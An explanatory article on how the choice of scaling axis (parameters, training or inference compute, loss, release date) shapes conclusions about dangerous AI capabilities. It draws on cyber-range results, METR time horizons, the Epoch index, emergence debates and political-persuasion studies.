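# How the choice of scaling axis changes conclusions about dangerous AI capabilities

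## What can a dangerous capability be plotted against?

A dangerous capability of an AI model is a skill that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding someone towards a biological weapon. Government institutes and AI developers test models for such skills and plot the scores to judge how fast the skills are growing and which models need closer control. The scaling axis is the quantity they plot the scores against. It can be the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the amount of text the model learned from, the computation used to train it, its error in predicting text, the computation it uses when it runs, or its release date. The apparent trend depends on which quantity the analyst picks.

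In July 2026, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and a complete break-in requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, each about three quarters of an English word. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average over ten attempts. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released a month earlier, averaged step 11, and the strongest US models averaged step 28.5.

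Kimi K3 came out a month after GLM-5.2 and got six steps further. Kimi K3 is also larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card gives it 2.8 trillion parameters, while Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which also lists rival models, gives GLM-5.2 744 billion. But DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* showed that it did worse than GLM-5.2 on the same network. DeepSeek V4-Pro is the oldest of the three, so the scores rise steadily when plotted by release date but dip in the middle when plotted by parameter count. AISI itself plotted the network results against tokens spent during the attack. On that chart, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 on slightly fewer tokens than any other model, then stalled at step 11.

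### How developers make and run a model

In pretraining, a developer adjusts a network's parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a huge body of text. This stage sets two of the quantities on the list: the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Pretraining also uses training compute and produces a pretraining loss, which is the model's average error on text held back from training.

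N is ambiguous for models that have two parameter counts. Llama 3.1 405B is a "dense" model, which uses every parameter for every token. Most of the recent open models mentioned here use a "mixture-of-experts" design, which sends each token through only part of the network. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, of which 104 billion are active. A chart of capability against size can look quite different depending on whether it uses total or active parameters.

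Post-training turns the raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions, writes working code and reasons through problems. DeepSeek, for example, first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work (tasks in which a model acts through software tools). Each specialist learned from high-quality examples and then from reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. DeepSeek then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists could do. These steps add training compute and may add a great deal of capability, but they do not change N, and by convention D and the pretraining loss describe the model before post-training.

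The last stage is running the finished model, which engineers call inference. The parameters no longer change, but every token the model reads or writes takes computation, and a user can let it work for longer on the same problem. DeepSeek found that V4-Flash, a smaller model in the same series with 13 billion active parameters, came close to V4-Pro on reasoning tasks when it was allowed more tokens for thinking, though it still trailed on knowledge and on the hardest agent tasks. Inference compute therefore depends on the test or deployment as much as on the model, so one model can occupy many points along that axis.

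### Counting the compute

Researchers count compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6ND

The 6 comes from adding two steps in training. Processing one token takes a multiplication and an addition for each active parameter, or about 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4N. Together they take 6N operations per token, or 6ND over D tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this estimate against a detailed count for models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters and found that the detailed count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the estimate.

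For a mixture-of-experts model, N in this formula has to be the number of active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) follows this convention in its table of recent open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using its total of 1.6 trillion parameters instead would give a figure 33 times too high.

Analysts also disagree about what counts as training compute. Here it includes post-training, so 6ND gives a lower bound. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, preferred to count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pretraining compute, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. They also cited estimates that enhancements after pretraining can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If both figures are right, post-training can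 move a model well up the vertical axis while barely moving it along the horizontal one. The percentages predate the reasoning models that developers now train at length with reinforcement learning, so post-training's share is probably larger today. Better algorithms also weaken the link between training compute and capability, so some analysts use effective compute, which restates training compute as the FLOP an older method would have needed for the same result.

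The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of inference compute. Running a model doesn't adjust its parameters, so each token takes about 2N FLOP rather than 6N. An attack on "The Last Ones" that used its full 100 million tokens would take DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly 10^19 FLOP, about a millionth of its pretraining compute. This estimate ignores the extra compute needed to handle long texts and the compute saved by reusing earlier work. Kimi K3 has 2.6 times as many active parameters as GLM-5.2 and would use roughly 2.6 times as much compute for the same number of tokens, so a test that gives both models an equal token budget does not give them equal inference compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that the inference compute of a widely used system, added up across all users, can far exceed its training compute.

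### The loss law

Knowing C does not tell anyone how good the model is, because a developer can spend the same compute on a large model and little text or on a small model and a lot of text. Hoffmann and colleagues, then at DeepMind, wanted to know which split was best. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula to the losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

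L is the pretraining loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in a text. A lower loss is better. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the part of the error that no model could remove, since text is never wholly predictable. An E of 1.69 corresponds to choosing among about five equally likely tokens. A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and doubling N cuts it by about a fifth. B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens, and doubling D cuts it by a little less than a fifth. Both penalties shrink towards zero without reaching it, so each further doubling reduces the loss by less.

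DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives it a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25 in the formula. Chinchilla, which DeepMind built to test the law, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for penalties of 0.08 and 0.16. The formula therefore predicts a loss about 0.06 lower for Chinchilla on the same compute budget, and Chinchilla did beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. A chart against parameters would place Chinchilla to the left of Gopher, and a chart against compute would place them at the same horizontal position, so loss is the only one of the three axes that puts the two models in the right order.

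*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the law describes Hoffmann and colleagues' own data well, but that its predictions for large training runs get worse the further they extrapolate from the small runs used to fit it. The law also covers only pretraining, so it doesn't include post-training or inference compute, or any particular skill.

### What dangerous-capability evaluations measure

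A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. Cybersecurity tests vary in size. Each of AISI's narrow tasks tests one skill, such as taking apart a compiled program to see how it works, at a level from technical non-expert to expert. In its comparison of open models, AISI used 70 of these tasks and allowed five attempts at each. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 real flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets towards taking control through each one. A cyber range like "The Last Ones" chains many such problems together, so a model must also plan and keep going.

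Loss is a poor guide to any single result of this kind because it averages over every sort of text, very little of which concerns browser flaws. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that loss falls quite smoothly as training compute grows, while practical abilities improve less evenly. Smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and scores then rose well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting nearer to the answer, but that is often the scoring that matters for a cyberattack.

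General benchmarks are a better axis, but they can also mislead. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 92.9%, a difference within the margin of error. On ExploitBench, a hacking test, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. The report's other results suggest that at least part of this contrast arises because both models scored near the maximum on GPQA Diamond, which left little room for a difference, and not because hacking is a separate skill that general tests miss. On PortBench, a harder test of rewriting software in another programming language, Mythos Preview also led, by 80.1% to 41.7%.

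A high score on a dangerous task does not necessarily mean a high risk. "The Last Ones" has no defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a path that its builders meant an attacker to find. AISI and CAISI took Kimi K3's single complete run as evidence that it can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a foothold, which is far short of a threat to every company. They also switched off the system-level safeguards on the closed US models to measure the most those models could do, but ordinary users have to deal with those safeguards. The amount of harm also depends on who wants to cause it and how well society can defend itself.

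Some researchers include safeguards in the measurement. *FUSE* (2026) defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an outside adversary advance along a path to misuse. It scores what the model knows, how often it refuses, and how harmful its answers are when it complies. Across 12 commercial models released over 41 months, chemical and biological knowledge rose within every model family. Defences changed in different directions, and the severity of the answers that got through varied by no more than 8.6 points. On this evidence, a rise in knowledge cannot be taken as a rise in danger, whatever is on the horizontal axis.

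### Coverage thresholds and evaluation triggers

Regulators and developers use these quantities to set coverage thresholds and evaluation triggers. A coverage threshold is a number above which a law or rule applies to a model or its developer, such as the 10^25 FLOP of training compute in the EU's AI Act. An evaluation trigger is a change, such as a certain amount of further training, that requires a developer to rerun dangerous-capability evaluations.

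A coverage threshold has to work early, at low cost and across many companies, including some that would rather not be covered. Heim and Koessler defended training compute as an initial filter on these grounds, noting that a developer can estimate it before training starts and that outsiders such as compute providers can check it. They called it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and wanted closer tests to decide what precautions a model needs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to risk, similarly ranks training compute lowest in both accuracy and cost, followed by general benchmarks and then dangerous-capability evaluations.

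An evaluation trigger determines when a developer already under the rule must test again because results for an earlier version may no longer hold. A measure that works well for coverage can fail completely at this. Z.ai's GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2 all have 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. A coverage threshold set in parameters would treat all three alike, which may be reasonable, but an evaluation trigger set in parameters would not have required new tests for either update, even though CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

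## How can the same models support different conclusions?

Two measures dominate arguments about how fast AI is improving. One is the time horizon, which the nonprofit testing group METR defines on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which a model is expected to succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the time skilled people needed, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, that length was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

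The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, on a scale where Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Neither measure is a dangerous-capability evaluation, although some of METR's tasks involve cybersecurity. But both cover many models over several years, so they are useful for showing the effect of changing the axis.

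### From a trend in time to a trend in compute

METR's first estimate, for models from 2019 to early 2025, was that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. Training compute grew over the same years, so an analyst can also plot those models against compute. Converting one trend into the other takes two growth rates. If the horizon H doubles every d months and compute C grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years

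H = H₀ × 2^(12t/d) and C = C₀ × g^t

Eliminating t leaves

H ∝ C^k, where k = (12/d) × ln 2 / ln g

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months, the horizon grows 3.3-fold a year and k is about 0.8, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with a sixfold longer horizon. With the same compute growth but a doubling time of 3.5 months, the horizon grows almost elevenfold a year and k is about 1.6, so a tenfold increase in compute goes with a 38-fold longer horizon.

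The exponent k compares the horizon's growth rate with that of compute, so it changes when either rate does. It is therefore not a direct measure of returns to compute, although a value below 1 looks like diminishing returns and a value above 1 looks like increasing returns. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months while a shortage of chips or money limited developers to doubling their compute each year, the line against date would stay straight, but the line against compute would bend upwards to an exponent of 1.7. Something other than compute, such as better algorithms, would be supplying more of the gain, but an analyst who saw only the compute chart might report that capability had taken off.

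METR's later estimates are closer to the faster case. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and about three months for 2025 alone. With the same assumed growth in compute, these doubling times give exponents of 1.4 and 1.8. The best models have since become too capable for the tasks to measure well. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

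METR's newest estimate of the pace, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), instead uses AECI, a capability index of Anthropic's models. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR's overall judgement is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

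Epoch AI's newest trend, from data it accessed in September 2026, shows the best score on its index rising linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024. Because the index rises by a fixed number of points each year, while the time horizon grows by a multiple, a single division converts the trend to compute. Compute growth of 4.5 times a year is 0.65 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic axis, so 14 points a year becomes about 21 points for each tenfold increase in compute. This is also an illustration, and it does not mean that ten times the compute would raise the score by 21 points.

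### Too many causes for one line

Over the years these charts cover, developers built larger models, trained them on more text with more compute, found better algorithms, did more post-training and had the models generate more reasoning before answering. A plot of capability against any one of these changes also reflects the effects of the others.

A little algebra shows how badly. Suppose that the index score S depends on compute and on everything else that improves with time:

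S = a × log₁₀ C + b × t

Suppose a model's capability score S rises by a points for each tenfold increase in training compute C, and by b points a year for other reasons. If log₁₀ C rises by 0.65 a year, S rises by 0.65a + b points a year. On Epoch AI's line, that total is 14, but the chart would look the same if compute accounted for all of the rise (a ≈ 21, b = 0), about half of it (a ≈ 11, b = 7) or none of it (a = 0, b = 14). Adding more models whose compute follows the same steady rise wouldn't separate a from b. That takes models that break the pattern, such as two with the same pretraining and different post-training.

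DeepSeek released such a pair, DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 a month later. The company built R1 from the same pretrained base as V3 through further training, mostly reinforcement learning, that taught it to work through a problem at length before answering. V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index and R1 scores 139.7, and their 90% ranges do not overlap. The two models have the same horizontal position on a chart against parameters, training tokens or pretraining loss, so none of these axes can account for the gap. Comparing the models also doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the extra training and how much from the longer thinking.

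Models like R1 are called reasoning models, and the gap appears across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, repeatedly fitting each curve to earlier models and scoring its predictions for later ones. On three of the measures (the Epoch index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best fit was two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

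In Epoch AI's September figures, the trend line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the line for other models rises by 6. The reasoning line was already almost 5 points higher when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, and it was 8 points higher by the end of February 2025. A single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would rise by 11 points a year, which is too slow for the reasoning models and too fast for the others.

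The cause of the break is less clear. As Epoch AI points out, heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and the use of reasoning tokens all arrived within the same few months. Whether a model is labelled a reasoning model also depends largely on its release date. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5, from February 2025, as a reasoning model, so reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap for less than half a year. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well on any single measure.

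In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI looked for a break by date instead. It dated a 90% acceleration of the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, and a 40% acceleration of METR's horizon to October 2024. The two accounts may be compatible, since a fitted line that can change slope but can't jump tends to bend early when the data contain a jump. But they point to different months, and someone trying to explain an April acceleration could easily have settled on the wrong cause.

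WeirdML, the fourth measure, showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions, and adds that a change in trend is hard to detect with only one year of earlier data. The measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, giving reinforcement learning a clear signal. Many hacking tasks share that property, but coaching a novice through a laboratory procedure mostly does not, so the acceleration is weaker evidence about biological weapons than about cyberattacks.

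### Pooling generations

Mixing different kinds of model on one chart can also reverse a trend. The six models in this table are hypothetical.

| Model | Generation | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Older | 100 billion | 20 |
| A2 | Older | 200 billion | 30 |
| A3 | Older | 400 billion | 40 |
| B1 | Newer | 25 billion | 40 |
| B2 | Newer | 50 billion | 50 |
| B3 | Newer | 100 billion | 60 |

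Within each generation, doubling the parameters adds 10 points. But a least-squares line through all six models falls by 2 points per doubling, because the newer models are both smaller and better. Both calculations are correct, and the reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A developer deciding whether to build a larger version of its current model needs the slope within a generation. The pooled slope reflects which models happen to be on the market, and a regulator would be wrong about every model in the table if they took it as evidence that size is harmless.

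Real models show a milder version of this pattern. On Epoch AI's index, Meta's Llama 2 models range from 98 points with 7 billion parameters to 114 with 70 billion, and its Llama 3 models range from 116 with 8 billion to 123 with 70 billion. The smallest Llama 3 model scores a little above the largest Llama 2 model despite having about a ninth as many parameters, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. A line fitted to all of these models' scores against parameter count still slopes upwards, but choosing models from different companies can easily reverse the slope. Microsoft's phi-3-mini, from April 2024, scored 117 with 3.8 billion parameters, while Falcon-180B, from September 2023, scored 112 with 180 billion.

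Grouping also affects how to read the acceleration at Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, redraws METR's chart by model family. Anthropic's largest models belonged to its Opus family until the company introduced a new family, Mythos. METR's chart has a single line that becomes 1.9 times as steep after a bend. With the families separated, the points can be read as a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. The exercise is informal, and dprkay had to guess which family one unnamed model belonged to, but the difference matters for forecasts. If part of the rise came from a single move to a new class of model, extending the steeper line into 2027 would assume a similar move every few months.

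Analysts make a similar choice when they decide which releases to include. Epoch AI's trend uses only models that set a new record when they came out. Its full table for 2026 also contains small and cheap models such as Google's Gemma 4 31B, which scored 142 in April, when the record was about 160. Plotting every model would put models released in the same month almost 20 points apart, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier. A record-only chart is the better guide to the most dangerous existing model. The models below the record matter more for estimating how many people can get hold of a given capability.

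### Reading a trend from a short range

A slope based on a few recent models can depend heavily on the starting date. Epoch AI's public scores can be used to check the speed-up after October 2025. The best score rose from 150.3 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro in October 2025 to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 18 points a year. From OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to GPT-5 Pro, the rate was 9.5 points a year. On these figures, progress sped up 1.9-fold, the same as METR's number for Anthropic. But if the earlier period starts three months sooner, with o1-mini, its rate becomes 12.8 points a year and the speed-up shrinks to 1.4-fold.

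Neither starting point is obviously right, and the 90% ranges on these scores are three to six points wide. So it remains reasonable to read the scores either as the single straight line that Epoch AI draws through the whole period or as a modest acceleration.

Extrapolation by model size has a longer record of errors. In 2022 a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov, Pieler and colleagues, 2023) reported 11 of them. One task asked a model to finish a well-known saying with an unexpected word. Larger models had memorised the sayings better and were more likely to give the usual ending despite the instruction. Another task gave worked examples in which every wise bet had happened to win, then asked whether a new bet had been wise given the odds. Larger models more readily drew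 the wrong lesson from the examples and judged the bet by whether it had paid off.

Those results showed a clear downward trend with size over a wide range of models. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei, Kim, Tay and colleagues, 2022) extended the range by running the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed a steady decline. On six, scores fell and then recovered as the models grew, and on the remaining one they rose.

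Wei and colleagues' proposed explanation is that such tasks contain an easier task that leads to the wrong answer. The smallest models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models can do only the easier one, so they score below chance. The largest models can ignore the easier task and do the intended one.

These experiments used older models, and even with those, a worked example or an instruction to reason step by step removed much of the problem. But the range of models tested still matters. On more than half of the tasks, the trend across all the models in the contest reversed within the next fivefold increase in compute. A flat or falling score on a dangerous task among small models is therefore poor evidence that a larger model will be safe.

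### Smooth progress and sudden scores

The choice of score can create a bend in a scaling curve as easily as the choice of horizontal axis can. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models", a 2022 paper led by Google researchers, lists dozens of "emergent" abilities, which it defines as those absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. One example is the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores. If dangerous capabilities emerge in this way, tests on current models won't show whether future models will have them.

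Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps in measured ability came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each token of an L-token answer right with probability p, a rule that accepts only a perfect answer gives a score of about p^L. For a long answer, this score stays close to zero while p improves steadily, and climbs fast only when p gets near 1.

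"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability can result from the scoring rule, using GPT-3's arithmetic. When answers received partial credit based on how many tokens were wrong, the sudden rise became gradual. Larger test sets also showed that the smaller models' accuracy was low but above chance, where a small set had recorded zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one that required an exact match and one that required the model to rank the correct option first. A strict enough scoring rule also produced apparent jumps in image models.

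The 32-step break-in on "The Last Ones", the simulated corporate network, can illustrate this. We assume that a model has the same chance of passing each step and that an attempt ends at the first failure.

| Chance of passing each step | Average steps completed | Attempts that complete the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

From the top row to the bottom, the average number of steps triples while the rate of complete break-ins rises about 21-fold. With ten attempts, as Kimi K3 had, a model in the top row would have a 70% chance of recording no complete break-ins, in which case a pass-or-fail chart would show it at zero.

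The usual reply is that the pass-or-fail score may be the one that matters. An intruder who stops at step 31 has not taken over the network, and a weapon recipe with one fatal mistake does not produce a weapon. Smooth improvement on the individual steps is not reassuring if the harm comes from completing the whole task. This is consistent with the result from Schaeffer and colleagues, who disputed that the change is unpredictable but never denied that large models can do things small ones can't. It makes sense to use both scores, with partial credit to see a capability coming and complete success to judge how much harm it could do now. Partial progress can itself cause harm, for example when an intruder steals files halfway through.

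Partial credit can't always give early warning, because real failures are less evenly spread than the table assumes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. GLM-5.2's attack on "The Last Ones" stalled at step 11 no matter how many more tokens it used. When one hard step blocks progress, the average score stays flat until a later model gets past it. That model may then complete several easier steps as well, in which case even a partial-credit chart would show a jump.

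### Scales without a natural unit

Whether progress is "accelerating" also depends on what counts as an equal amount of progress. Capability has no fixed unit like the minute or the FLOP, and critics of both METR's chart and Epoch AI's index argue that the curves' shape comes partly from the scale.

The index shows how this happens. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, set out the method behind it, with about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. They assume that each model has a single capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how quickly scores on it rise. Leaving aside guessing, the expected score is

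score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One more unit of capability brings it to 73%, a second to 88% and a third to 95%. The S-curve treats these as equal steps, though nothing in the benchmark results requires it. Define x = e^C and y = e^D, and the same formula becomes

score = x^α / (x^α + y^α)

Both versions predict exactly the same scores, so benchmark results cannot be used to choose between them. But if successive models improve linearly on C, they improve exponentially on x. METR's curve has the second form, where x is the time horizon and y is how long the task takes a human. A straight line on the index and an exponential in the time horizon can therefore describe the same progress.

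The gap between two Claude models can look ordinary or very large depending on the scale. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. They score 150.0 and 155.0 on Epoch AI's index, which is an ordinary step. METR estimates their 50% time horizons at about 293 and 719 minutes. The increase of about 426 minutes is larger than all the progress AI had made on this measure up to Opus 4.5. It is also about 1.3 doublings, which again sounds ordinary.

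Doublings in task length may not be equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs. The fitted curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range are hardly any harder for a model. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models improving at a constant rate would appear to improve faster on METR's chart as they entered that range and more slowly as they left it.

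The human times are also uncertain. METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with this kind of uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that multiplies all human times by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test.

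A slope that is robust on METR's tasks may not carry over to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from the Epoch index with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Much of that gap is expected, since METR itself cautions that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy ones. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company is too short a range to settle that, for the reasons above, and the comparison relies on horizons inferred from an index, not measured by METR.

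Some conclusions hold on any scale. If one model scores higher than another, rescaling the vertical axis cannot change their order. Comparisons along the horizontal axis, whether it shows time or compute, hold too. GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the Epoch index in June 2026, seven months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro became the first model to pass that level. Rescaling the index would not change that delay, nor would it change how much less compute a newer model needed to reach a given score.

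A sharp bend is also more trustworthy than a gentle curve. Any smooth rescaling of the axis multiplies the slopes just before and just after a bend by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but the right rescaling can straighten a gentle curve completely. This makes the sudden break that Epoch AI found more credible than claims that progress is gradually bending upwards. However, the test itself can also cause a sharp bend. METR's task set combines very short tasks with much longer ones from other collections, and benchmark makers turned to harder reasoning problems at about the time that reasoning models appeared, so some of the 2024 acceleration on both charts could come from the tests.

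## What do parameter count and training data reveal?

Developers change more than size between released models, so a chart of those models cannot isolate the effect of size. To isolate it, experimenters give models of many sizes the same post-training. Some of the most careful experiments of this kind study political persuasion, which researchers treat as a potentially dangerous capability because a model that changes minds cheaply could help someone manipulate an election.

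### Persuasion and model size

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and good answers. The other two, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, are closed models of unpublished size, which the researchers assumed to be 300 billion parameters. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues. In April and May 2024, 25,982 US adults read one of these messages, a message by a human writer, or nothing, then rated their agreement with the policy.

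A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. The effect grew by about 0.9 points with each doubling of parameter count (1.26 points per unit of its natural logarithm). Qwen1.5-7B, with 7 billion parameters, was about as persuasive as the two closed models. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human writers.

The "diminishing returns" in the title depend partly on the axis. When parameters are plotted on an ordinary scale, each extra billion parameters adds less persuasion than the one before, but on a logarithmic scale the same fit is a straight line. Developers tend to scale in multiples, so a forecast depends on whether that straight line continues.

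Hackenburg and colleagues think the gains from adding parameters probably level off. An S-shaped curve fitted their data slightly better than a straight line did. It predicts a gain of less than 1 point from 300 billion to 3 trillion parameters, and 1.25 points from 300 billion to 30 trillion. The straight line predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. But when the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the average errors of the two curves were almost the same, at 1.40 and 1.47, so the data are barely enough to distinguish two forecasts that differ more than fourfold at 30 trillion parameters.

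Task competence is a second reason to expect persuasiveness to flatten as models grow. The researchers checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Small models often failed these checks, while the closed models never did. Once the analysis took these scores into account, size no longer significantly predicted persuasiveness. Much of the increase in persuasiveness with size may therefore come from small models learning to do the task at all, which larger models can already do. The researchers treat this explanation as tentative because they could not assign competence to models at random.

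### Conversation, post-training and prompting

A chatbot can also answer objections, unlike a single written message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied conversations between 76,977 UK adults and 19 models from December 2024 to May 2025. Each participant discussed one of 707 political positions with one model, for nine minutes on average. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message, and over a third of its effect remained a month later.

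This study plots persuasion against pretraining compute rather than parameter count, which changes the order of the models. It calls this quantity "effective compute" but does not adjust for better algorithms. Llama 3 8B has fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B but used about twice the compute, because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, against 4 trillion for the Qwen model. Its compute is almost equal to that of Qwen1.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters.

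Across all the models, persuasion rose by 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The slope was 1.8 among the open models, which the researchers had post-trained identically. It was only 0.3 among models with their developers' own post-training, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so those models show no reliable effect of scale. The table compares the slope with the effects of the other changes the researchers tested.

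| Change | Gain in points | Effect before the change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute (extrapolated) | 1.6 | 10.6 |
| A hundred times the pretraining compute (extrapolated) | 3.2 | 10.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 | 8.6 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 | 7.3 |
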